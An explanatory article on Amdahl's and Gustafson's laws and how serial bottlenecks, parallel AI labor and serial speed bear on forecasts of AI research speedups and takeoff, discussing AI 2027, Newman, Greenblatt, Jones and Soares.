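# Fixed-size and scaled-problem views of how parallel AI labor speeds research and AI takeoff

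## Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law and what each holds fixed

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are computer science formulas for the gain from running a job on many processors at once. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives how many times faster a job of fixed size finishes. This speedup has a ceiling no matter how many processors are added. Gustafson's law, published in 1988 by John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories, gives how much larger a job the processors can finish in a fixed amount of time, a gain that keeps rising with almost every added processor.

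The formulas matter for AI because a system that can do research can also run as many copies working at the same time, which is called parallel AI labor. Whether a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers would finish its work sooner or do more work affects estimates of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

Two more terms help distinguish the possible answers. Latency is the calendar time from starting on a particular result to having it. Throughput is the amount of research done per unit of calendar time, across all problems. If a bakery goes from one oven to ten, its throughput rises tenfold because it can bake ten times as many loaves a day, but its latency stays the same because each loaf still spends forty minutes in the oven.

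### Amdahl's argument

Amdahl, who had designed IBM's System/360 computers, argued at a 1967 conference against the view that the future of computing lay in machines with many processors. He said that about 40% of the instructions that real programs executed were housekeeping, meaning steps that managed data and had to run one after another. Good engineering might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts his conclusion that parallel computing would reach at most five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

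Halving the 40% of the work that must run in sequence leaves 20%. Even if the other 80% took no time, the job would still need a fifth of its original time, so it could run at most five times faster. Cutting the 40% to a third of its size leaves about 13%, which limits the speedup to 7.5 times.

The general formula needs one quantity, the serial fraction, which is the share of a job's time that workers cannot divide among themselves. Set the time that one worker needs for the whole job to 1, and write s for the serial fraction of that one-worker run. The remaining 1 − s divides perfectly, so N workers get through it in (1 − s)/N. The whole job now takes s + (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the fixed-size speedup, the number of times sooner the same job finishes with N workers:

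fixed-size speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With a serial fraction of 10%, the speedup stays below 10 however many workers are added. Ten workers finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred workers 9.2 times and a thousand workers 9.9 times.

Amdahl made his argument in a 1967 debate with Daniel Slotnick about the ILLIAC IV, a machine in which one stream of instructions drove many processors. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), Amdahl estimated that its operating system would take up 25 to 45% of the processor cycles, so 64 processors would give a speedup of only two to four (the formula gives 2.2 to 3.8). He showed the algebra on his slides, and some years later Willis Ware repeated it in a RAND report and called it Amdahl's law. According to the tribute, Amdahl never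 meant the argument to cover machines whose processors each have their own memory and follow their own instructions, and late in life he became an enthusiast for them.

Nobody disputes Amdahl's formula, but his estimate of the serial fraction, s, was badly off. He was the leading expert of the day and confident in his estimate, yet later programs sped up far more than he foresaw. Anyone who applies the law to a new kind of work faces the same difficulty, because the speedup ceiling follows from s by simple algebra, but s has to come from observation.

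### Gustafson's reply

By the late 1980s Sandia had a machine with 1,024 processors, each with its own memory, and Amdahl's law suggested that most of them would go to waste. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) bases its objection on how people use computers. An engineer who gets a machine a thousand times as powerful usually makes the grid finer or adds time steps until the run again takes about as long as she is willing to wait, rather than running the same simulation faster. Gustafson therefore wrote that "it may be most realistic to assume run time, not problem size, is constant."

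He also observed that when the problem grew in the Sandia programs, the part that the processors could share grew with it, while loading the program, starting it up, and reading and writing data took about as long as before. He described this as a first approximation, and the rest of his case depends on it.

His formula starts from the parallel run, where Amdahl's starts from the one-worker run. Set the time of the run with N workers to 1, and write s' for the share of that time that goes on serial steps. During the remaining 1 − s' all N workers are busy. A single worker would need just as long for the serial steps, but N times as long for everything else. The scaled speedup is the number of times longer one worker would need for the larger job that N workers complete:

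scaled speedup = s' + (1 − s')N = N + (1 − N)s'

Gustafson credited the idea to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia, and some authors call it the Gustafson-Barsis law. Scaled speedup rises linearly with the number of workers. With s' at 10%, a thousand workers give a scaled speedup of 900, whereas Amdahl's formula gave 9.9 for a serial fraction of 10%.

The gap is just as wide for the small serial fractions that interested Sandia. With 1,024 processors and a serial fraction of 1%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 91 and Gustafson's gives 1,014. At 4%, the speedups are 24 and 983. The results differ because Amdahl's fraction is a share of a one-worker run and Gustafson's is a share of a 1,024-worker run, so the same percentage represents very different amounts of serial work.

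### Two speedups from one machine

*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) gives the full measurements behind the reply. The group measured three scientific programs in both ways. For the fixed-size speedup, they took a problem small enough to fit on one processor and spread it over more and more processors. For the scaled speedup, they gave every processor a problem of that same size, so the total work grew with the number of processors.

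| Program | Fixed-size speedup, 1,024 processors | Scaled speedup, 1,024 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Waves striking a barrier | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Bending of a loaded beam | 502 | 1,019 |

The run times behind the first row illustrate the difference between the two columns. The small wave problem, a grid of 192 by 192 points, took one processor 12,780 seconds, or about three and a half hours. All 1,024 processors together finished it in about 20 seconds. For the scaled version, each processor received a patch of 192 by 192 points, which made a grid of 6,144 by 6,144, and the group kept the number of time steps the same. That job took all the processors 12,824 seconds, 44 seconds longer than the small problem took on one. A single processor would have needed about five months for the scaled problem, but it did not have enough memory to run it, so the five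 months and the speedup of 1,020 are extrapolated.

Fixing the problem size per processor only roughly fixes the run time, because a finer model can also need more steps. The scaled beam problem would have taken more than a week to reach its answer on 1,024 processors, compared with four and a half hours for the small one on a single processor.

Gustafson's fixed-size results alone contradicted the pessimists. In 1985 Alan Karp had challenged the field to show a speedup of 200 on a real scientific program, and all three Sandia programs achieved more than twice that with the problem size fixed. From these speedups, the Sandia group estimated the serial fraction s at between 0.0006 and 0.001. Amdahl's most optimistic figure had been about 0.13, more than a hundred times as large.

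Even these small fractions were only partly serial work in the strict sense. If the small wave problem had been divided perfectly, it would have taken 12.5 seconds, 7.5 fewer than it did. Messages between processors took 2.6 of those extra seconds, and loading, input and output took 0.7. The other 4.2 were lost because each processor's piece of the grid was so small that the processor calculated less efficiently. A serial fraction inferred from an observed speedup therefore includes time lost by splitting up the job, which can change with the number of workers.

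### Why the two formulas agree

The Sandia results did not refute Amdahl's law, though many readers thought they did. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) shows this with a small example. A program runs for ten seconds on ten processors. It spends six of those seconds on serial steps and the other four using all ten processors, so s' is 0.6. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 10 − 9 × 0.6 = 4.6. Amdahl's formula gives about 1.6 with the same 0.6, which looks like a contradiction.

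The mistake is using 0.6 in both formulas. Amdahl's formula uses the serial fraction of the one-processor run. One processor would need 6 seconds for the serial steps and 4 × 10 = 40 seconds for the rest, or 46 seconds in all. The serial fraction is therefore 6/46, or 0.13. With s = 0.13, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

The conversion works for any number of workers:

s = s' / (s' + (1 − s')N)

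The denominator of this fraction, T, is the time one worker would need, measured in multiples of the parallel run's time. It is also Gustafson's scaled speedup. Then s is s'/T, and 1 − s is (1 − s')N/T. When both are substituted into Amdahl's s + (1 − s)/N, the N cancels, leaving (s' + 1 − s')/T, or 1/T. Amdahl's speedup is the reciprocal of that, T, the same as Gustafson's.

The notation added to the confusion. Gustafson's original printed note used s for both fractions, and only the version he later put on the web marks the second one with a prime. Gustafson and colleagues had already converted between the two in the longer Sandia paper, which reported s' as 0.0034 and s as about 0.000003 for the scaled wave problem.

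Others have since derived one formula from the other. Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, did so using only the fact that the serial part of a given job takes the same time on any number of processors. *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) goes further and calls Gustafson's law "simply a misinterpretation" of Amdahl's parameter. That criticism is fair to anyone who uses s' where s belongs, but it misses Gustafson's main point, which was about what users do when they get more processors. Algebra can't settle that question. The formulas agree about any single run, and their predictions differ only when the number of processors changes and the job may change too. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, writes that Amdahl keeps the split between serial and parallel work fixed as the machine grows, while Gustafson lets it shift.

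Shi's program shows this when the number of processors rises from ten to a hundred. The original job, which takes one processor 46 seconds, now takes 6 + 40/100 = 6.4 seconds. That is 7.2 times faster than on one processor, and no number of processors could raise the speedup above 46/6, about 7.7. If the running time instead stays at ten seconds, a hundred processors can do work that would take one processor 6 + 4 × 100 = 406 seconds, a scaled speedup of 40.6. The serial fraction s of this larger job is only 6/406, about 1.5%, and Amdahl's formula with that value also gives 40.6.

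The dispute is over which job to measure. *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) presents it as a choice between how short the response time can be and how large a problem fits into a given response time. Teachers now use "strong scaling" for a fixed problem and "weak scaling" for one that grows with the machine, as in the Australian National University's lecture slides *Performance Measures and Models* (2024). In this example, the original job finishes 7.2 times sooner even though the scaled speedup is 40.6, because scaled speedup measures the larger job. A user who chooses that larger job waits as long as before.

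The scaled figure also depends on Gustafson's observation that serial work stays constant as the problem grows. If the six serial seconds grew in proportion to the rest of the job, s would stay at 13% and the ceiling of 7.7 would still apply to the larger job. Serial work can grow somewhat without imposing that ceiling. In Karbowski's example, the serial part grows in proportion to the problem's size and the parallel part grows with the square of its size, so s still falls toward zero and the speedup still approaches the number of processors.

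### From processors to researchers

The formulas can apply to research with AI workers in place of processors. If a laboratory's present workforce counts as one worker, N is the factor by which the workforce grows. The serial fraction s is then the share of a project's calendar time, at present staffing, that extra workers cannot shorten, such as time spent waiting for a long experiment whose outcome decides the next step.

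Fixed-size speedup is the right measure when the job is one named result, such as a proof of a particular theorem or a training method that reaches a particular level of performance, because people who want that result care about latency. A whole research program can take on more questions and answer them more thoroughly as workers are added, so the natural concern is throughput, which scaled speedup measures.

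There are also cases in between. Sun, Chen and Byna, in *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, give a formula that covers all of them. Let the divisible part of the job grow by a factor G when the workforce grows by a factor N:

speedup = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/N)

The numerator is the amount of work in the enlarged job and the denominator is the time it takes, both relative to the original job with the original workforce. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when G = 1 and to Gustafson's when G = N.

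Suppose a laboratory project takes twelve months, three of which extra workers cannot shorten, and the workforce then grows a thousandfold. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the three months stay fixed however large the project becomes.

| Growth in divisible work (G) | Calendar time | Work done, in months of the original laboratory | s for this job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
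| None (1) | 3.0 months | 12 | 25% | 4 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 months | 903 | 0.33% | 232 |
| 1,000-fold | 12 months | 9,003 | 0.033% | 750 |

Two forecasters could both be describing this laboratory when one says that a thousandfold increase in its workforce speeds research up fourfold and the other says 750-fold. The argument that slow steps will cap the gains from automated research rests on the first row. In the last row, the laboratory does as much work in a year as it used to do in 750 years, but if it puts everything into one large program, it still waits twelve months for the whole program to finish. The middle row may be the most instructive, because the laboratory does about 75 times as much work and its wait still falls by two thirds.

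The choice of baseline needs the same care here as it did at Sandia. In the enlarged laboratory in the last row, a quarter of the calendar time goes on steps that nobody can divide. That quarter is s', because it is measured on the run with the large workforce. Putting it into Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of four, when the actual speedup is 750. The quarter does correctly imply that adding even more workers could speed up this enlarged program by a further factor of four at most.

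Automation could also raise serial speed, which is how fast one AI worker thinks and acts compared with a human, as well as adding workers. Faster workers would shorten the three months and raise the ceiling if that time is spent on reasoning that has to proceed one step at a time, but would do little if it is spent waiting for a machine to finish an experiment. Amdahl similarly warned in 1967 that effort on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

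Shi points out that both formulas apply only if one worker and many workers take the same total number of steps. His counterexample is a slow sorting method in which the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Cutting the list into pieces, sorting each and merging them takes fewer comparisons overall, so ten processors can be more than ten times as fast as one that sorts the list whole. The Sandia programs increased the total number of steps by repeating some calculations on every processor, because this was faster than passing the results around. A large group of researchers may also change the total amount of work, either by finding a better way to divide a problem or by solving parts of it several times over.

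Finally, scaled speedup measures the amount of work done, which is not the same as progress. The large wave simulation at Sandia had 1,024 times as many grid points as the small one, which made its two-dimensional grid 32 times finer in each direction. Whether the result was a thousand times as useful to the engineers depends on the waves and barriers they were studying, which neither formula takes into account.

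## The view that unaccelerated steps cap the speedup

Amdahl's ceiling applies whenever part of a job stays slow, whatever speeds up the rest. So a skeptic about fast takeoff can accept that AI will become superb at most research tasks and still expect a modest overall speedup. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, made this argument in April 2025 against a well-known forecast. Defenders of the forecast replied that some of the slow steps would get faster, and Newman partly agreed.

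### More than a century of work in one year

Newman was arguing against AI 2027, a scenario published that month in which AI systems overtake humans at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supplied the estimates for the last part of the scenario. They set four milestones and made two estimates for each. The human-only time is how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help and with a fixed stock of computing hardware. The AI research progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with humans alone. They count only software improvements.

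| Milestone | What the system can do | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and in many copies | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 95 years | 250 |
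| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | | 2,000 |

The human-only times add up to well over a century, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the whole sequence to take about one calendar year because AI would speed up the work. The 19-year gap, for example, would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. They assumed that the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 during this gap, which gives a median of 0.3 years.

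Their estimates were very uncertain. Their 80% range for the last human-only gap runs from 2.4 to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence from June 2027 to after 2100. They published a new model in December 2025, but the debate over Amdahl's law concerned the original multipliers.

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that speedups of this size are possible "only if every tiny detail of the R&D process is amenable to acceleration." A researcher who works 40 hours a week works about 2,000 hours a year. To reach a multiplier of 2,000, the work that AI doesn't speed up must total less than one hour of that year. The limit is one working day for a multiplier of 250 and two working weeks for a multiplier of 25.

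Newman doubted that the unaccelerated work would be so small, because building AI models involves much more than designing and running experiments. Laboratories also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and informally judge how a model behaves. He expected the list to grow as models move into fields such as law, where developers may need outside experts to judge the output. If nobody can quickly tell whether a model has improved at a subjective task, progress on that task will be slow even if all the other work is fast. He added that programmers who optimize complex systems often find that Amdahl's law limits them at speedups as small as a factor of two.

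He gave a numerical example of the argument in a comment thread under the post *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* (2025). In his example, AI research consists of 200 activities, each of which makes up at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but at the other ten it is only slightly better than people, or worse than them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

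The speedup would reach 100 only if the other 190 activities took no time. If the 40 middling activities made up a fifth of the work and went twenty times faster, they would still take 1% of the original time, and the ceiling would fall to 50.

The commenter who started the thread suggested that Amdahl's law could also shorten forecast timelines. In the commenter's example, 199 activities each take humans one year and one more takes a hundred. A system that is half as good as people at some of the 199 but a hundred times better at the slow one would do in two years what takes people a hundred. Newman answered that this requires human research to depend on a single long task, and he did not believe it does.

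Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the Amdahl objection and argued that it wrongly treats the list of tasks as fixed. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments, and AI does not speed up implementation. Amdahl's formula then limits the overall speedup to a factor of two. But if AI is much better than people at choosing which experiments to run, researchers learn more from each one and need fewer to reach the same result. Progress can then more than double, even though each experiment takes as long to implement as before.

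Newman accepted that this could happen but thought it would cover only some of the bottlenecks, since better experiments would not help with cleaning data or recruiting experts. He also expected research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, to arrive well after the skill of carrying them out, too late to help with the early milestones. Lifland disagreed about the order, and neither had strong evidence.

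### Amdahl's law as an average

Amdahl's formula is a kind of average, which makes it easier to see what the ceiling depends on. Suppose a job consists of tasks that take shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the original time, and AI makes those tasks a₁, a₂ and so on times faster. The new time is the sum of the pieces, so

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (p₁/a₁ + p₂/a₂ + ...)

The overall speedup is the weighted harmonic mean of the individual speedups, and small values dominate it. If half of a job becomes a million times faster and the other half stays the same, the ordinary average of the two speedups is about 500,000, but the harmonic mean is just under 2.

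The economist Benjamin Jones has built a model of research in which the harmonic mean is one case among many. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the rate of progress proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task and θ (theta) measures how much weak tasks hold back the rest. With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and brilliance at one task makes up for failure at another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which Jones identifies with Amdahl's law. As θ falls toward minus infinity, only the weakest task matters.

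In Jones's model, laboratories can also move their budgets between tasks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that take up a third of research spending, and θ is −1. If every other task kept the resources it had, progress would be 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times faster, as in Amdahl's formula. But the laboratory also spends the freed third on the remaining tasks, so each gets 1.5 times its old resources, and progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times faster.

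If u is the share of spending on tasks that AI leaves untouched, the ceiling for infinitely capable AI is

ceiling = (1/u)^(1 − 1/θ)

The table applies this formula to three values of u.

| Share AI leaves untouched (u) | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) | θ = −1 | Absolute bottlenecks (θ → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

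The last column equals Amdahl's 1/s. It describes a project that needs a fixed amount of every task and can move resources to whichever tasks remain.

Newman's ten slow activities belong in the bottom row, where the ceiling is 100 or 10,000 depending on θ. The ceiling is 10,000 only if staff and money freed from the other 190 activities can speed up the remaining ten. Extra people could plausibly speed up cleaning data or writing evaluations, but extra people and money can't speed up a step that occupies one mind for months or a machine run that takes a month.

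Jones relies mainly on his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor for the value of θ. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median one. Those estimates come from differences among human collaborators, so they may not apply to differences between people and machines.

Jones also points to research tools that already far outperform humans. His computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by anything like that factor. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, similarly sped up one step of drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

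His model implies that the speedup depends more on how many research tasks AI can do than on how well it does them. If θ = −1 and a field already spends a third of its budget on machines, infinitely capable AI that takes over those machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones can make progress at most four times faster. If it takes over nine tenths of the human tasks, the limit is 225 times. A tenfold speedup requires AI to do roughly half of what human researchers now do.

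Jones is more pessimistic about fields that depend on physical equipment. If half of the machine spending goes to telescopes, buildings and other things that AI cannot replace, infinitely capable AI in the other half speeds up progress by only 44%. But he writes that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design.

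The model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a ceiling of the same form. Even with unlimited effective compute, meaning an unlimited supply of automated research labor, an economy could do only a finite amount of research. That amount depends on the number of human researchers and the share of tasks that only they can do. As automated labor increases, those tasks make up a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually set its pace. Adding AI workers brings the economy closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it, while automating more kinds of task does.

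### Research that needs long serial thought

The models of averages assume that a laboratory can speed up a lagging task by putting more resources into it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argued in a 2022 note on differential technological development that some research cannot be sped up this way. He was writing about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend.

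Soares imagined that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Forty people could finish the program in 25 years, and adding more would not shorten it. In Amdahl's terms, the fixed-size speedup over one person is at most 40.

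He applied this argument to researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by the alignment work it makes possible. If AI as capable as humans is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves 24 years, one fewer than the 25 that alignment needs. That would be too few even if the same research also completed all 900 person-years of divisible work.

Soares thought that studying the behavior of existing AI systems can be split among many people, because each can make their own observations. His main example of serial work was finding the right concepts for a theory of minds. He compared it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and thought such results were hard to get without someone spending years alone with the problem. He also believed that fields often advance through slightly wrong concepts. One generation builds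 technical tools on them, and a later generation learns the tools while young enough to see the subject differently. He wrote that if alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

These examples show that some great ideas took individuals many years. They are weaker evidence that a large, well-organized group could not have found the ideas sooner, because no such group tried. Soares presented the numbers as a toy model and said his real view was more complicated. Still, the argument identifies work that no number of extra researchers could speed up, and it does not depend on AI being bad at anything.

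The delay depends on how fast the researchers think. Soares's 25 years are years of human thought, and an AI worker that reasons thirty times as fast as a person could get through 25 years of reasoning in ten months. Faster thinking does less to shorten the part of the delay that comes from one generation succeeding another, because copies of a single AI model might all share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this lack of diversity would cut the pace of research to between 28% and 95% of what it would otherwise be.

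### Greenblatt's two replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered Newman in the comments with an argument about definitions and an argument about speed.

He pointed out that the milestones depend on a system's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher has to match or beat the best humans at everything the job involves, including any activity that would otherwise slow the work. A system that lagged at ten of Newman's 200 activities would not have reached the milestone. Lifland agreed with the main point but added that a system could qualify despite being worse than humans at a few activities, as long as it still did the whole job thirty times faster. Newman was startled to learn how broad the definition was. Greenblatt thought such a system would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except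 vision.

According to this reply, the slow activities affect an earlier part of the forecast. If AI struggles with data collection or subjective judgment, the superhuman AI researcher arrives later, so the 25-fold multiplier starts later. Greenblatt suggested that Newman's real disagreement was therefore with the human-only times, and Newman agreed.

The definition answers this view less well for the superhuman coder, which needs to excel only at engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already allowed for bottlenecks at that stage. They assumed that coding would go about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They attributed most of the fivefold gain to better use of computing hardware. Cheap, fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most promising project, run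 smaller experiments and lose fewer runs to bugs.

Greenblatt's argument about speed applies to any step that extra workers can't shorten. Suppose AI provides 900 times as much research labor as a laboratory's human staff. The laboratory can run 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, instead of 900 times as many at human speed. Even if AI is no better than people at Newman's ten activities and extra workers are useless there, those activities now take a thirtieth of the time, which raises the ceiling on the speedup from 100 to 3,000.

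Serial speed is easy to add to Amdahl's formula. If every worker is v times as fast as a human and there are N times as many of them, then

speedup = v / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The next table keeps the total labor at 900 times the human level and the undividable share at Newman's 1%.

| Workers (N) | Speed of each (v) | Speedup of the fixed job |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many | Human speed | 90 |
| 90 times as many | 10 times human speed | 476 |
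| 30 times as many | 30 times human speed | 698 |
| 9 times as many | 100 times human speed | 833 |

A laboratory finishes the job almost eight times sooner with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast than with the same amount of labor spread across 900 copies at normal speed. A forecast based only on the number of AI researchers therefore omits an important factor, their speed. Human organizations have never had this option, because they can hire more people but not people who think thirty times as fast.

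Greenblatt set computing aside by considering pure mathematics, which he assumed needs none. He would expect progress more than a thousand times as fast if there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed. The copies could do or learn every activity in the field, and they would do each one a thousand times faster. Newman's list of varied activities applies to mathematics as much as to AI research, so Greenblatt concluded that the list alone cannot rule out large speedups. Anyone arguing against large speedups has to identify something that does not speed up along with the workers, and in AI research the obvious candidate is computing.

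Newman replied that speed and numbers help little when quality is low. If AI systems choose experiments badly, a huge number of very fast ones will also choose badly, and people will have to keep choosing for them. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen before the superhuman researcher milestone but said the milestone's definition rules it out once the milestone is reached.

Greenblatt defended only part of the forecast. He thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

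### What speed is worth with limited computing

The formula gives a speedup of 698 for the 30-by-30 workforce, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate is far lower because they included the limits of computing hardware. They first imagined every researcher at a company working thirty times as fast with the same chips. Each hour of thought would then have a thirtieth as much computing. They estimated that this would cut research to 22% of the thirtyfold pace it would otherwise reach, for a speedup of about 7.

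They then multiplied the number of workers by thirty and estimated that this would make research only another three times faster. The extra workers could design experiments more carefully, monitor them and pursue work that needs few chips. With speed and numbers combined, 900 times the labor made research about 21 times faster. They raised this estimate because every worker would be as good as the best researcher and lowered it because the workers would lack diversity, which brought the total to 26.

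The evidence for these figures is thin. The 22% is based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of the computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because frontier laboratories depend more on computing, then extrapolated from a tenth of the computing to a thirtieth. The factor of three for extra workers came from brainstorming.

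A more direct survey had asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much faster AI capabilities would progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it to software progress alone, then adjusted for researcher quality, and arrived at a speedup of 24 times.

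They also tried listing every way superhuman researchers could speed up the work and multiplying the gains. The product was 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

All of these numbers are guesses, but Kokotajlo and Lifland did account for bottlenecks. They expected 900 times the labor to yield a multiplier in the twenties. The later multipliers of 250 and 2,000 also assume that research taste can improve far beyond the best human level, so that each experiment is much more informative. To estimate the effect of better taste, they surveyed eight researchers and engineers who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. They defined the superintelligent researcher as two such jumps above the best human, which multiplies progress by 3.25 squared,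 or about ten.

### What Newman withdrew and what he kept

In a follow-up, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that excels at what people with that job title do, which would leave many other activities untouched. The broader definition covers everything humans do in AI research, so none of that work remains as a bottleneck.

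The broader definition also gave him a reason to expect the milestones later. If a superhuman AI researcher is close to superhuman at everything, people will have to build such a system without a superhuman AI researcher's help. He thought he might raise his estimate of how long that would take, but he gave no new figure.

Newman still had trouble believing in the largest speedups, though he said this could be a failure of his intuition. A 2,000-fold speedup leaves no room for even minor obstacles that the AI systems cannot remove or work around. Supplies of computing, real-world data and human experts would all stay roughly constant while research sped up. He also pointed out that nobody had published a full account of what goes into building a new model, so neither side could check whether it included some 1% that AI could not speed up. He saw the rate of progress on messy tasks, where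 success is hard to verify, as the other open question.

### The slow corporations

Intuitions about extreme speedups are hard to test, so Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, asked instead how badly research would suffer if people were much slower. They compared three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

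| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | A realistic mixture | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a frontier AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research. Its 50 years represent one calendar year in which the AI staff think and work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with a fifth as many employees, who are 50 times slower and no better than the present median.

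Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output within the first tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they infer that full automation would speed up algorithmic progress by at least about ten times, with a best guess of 20. If limited computing power kept AutomatedCorp from doing much better than NormalCorp, then SlowCorp should do nearly as well as NormalCorp, since it has just as much computing power, but few people find that plausible.

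The argument requires the steps up and down to have similar effects, and Greenblatt and Lifland looked for reasons they might not. Large groups are harder to coordinate than small ones, so they cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. People also lose a larger share of their time to starting up and switching tasks in a one-week project than in a one-year project, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should.

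Greenblatt and Lifland also considered that companies may already have balanced their spending between people and chips. A farmer with the right amount of water for her land would lose most of her wheat if she had a hundredth of the water, but she would gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubted that AI research is balanced so delicately, because research kept advancing while the computing available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current era of AI.

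A commenter on the post thought this history supported a different conclusion. Computing grew enormously over more than a decade, and laboratories adapted as it grew, so their methods now suit the present ratio of labor to computing. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week to use them, which is too short for even a normal training run. A company suddenly put in that position would struggle because none of its usual ways of working would suit it.

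The commenter argued that if AI research had always had so few workers for so many chips, training runs would use many more chips at once and finish within a day, and laboratories would have automated much of the testing that staff now do by hand. A SlowCorp from that world would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, and nobody knows how much less.

This weakens the inference considerably. Part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from using methods designed for a different company, and that part is no evidence of how much automation would help. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, although the commenter thought it would have plenty of working time to change them. The thought experiment still shows that computing cannot be the only thing that matters, unless SlowCorp would barely suffer, but it provides much less support for a figure of 10 or 20.

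### Steps that wait for experiments

Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison also leaves out the time experiments take. If the table is read literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run, but the actual company has only one calendar year. They therefore told readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp gets from longer runs and any trouble SlowCorp has fitting its runs into a week. Ignoring these effects is reasonable for a comparison of labor, but it leaves out the steps that faster thinking would shorten least.

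A week-long training run takes a week whether the researcher waiting for it is a person or an AI system that thinks 50 times as fast. For the AI system, that week amounts to nearly a year of working time. It can use the time to plan the next experiment, study earlier results or work on something else, but it has to wait if its next decision depends on the outcome of the run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the real-world bottlenecks that benchmarks of AI research skill don't capture, since it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

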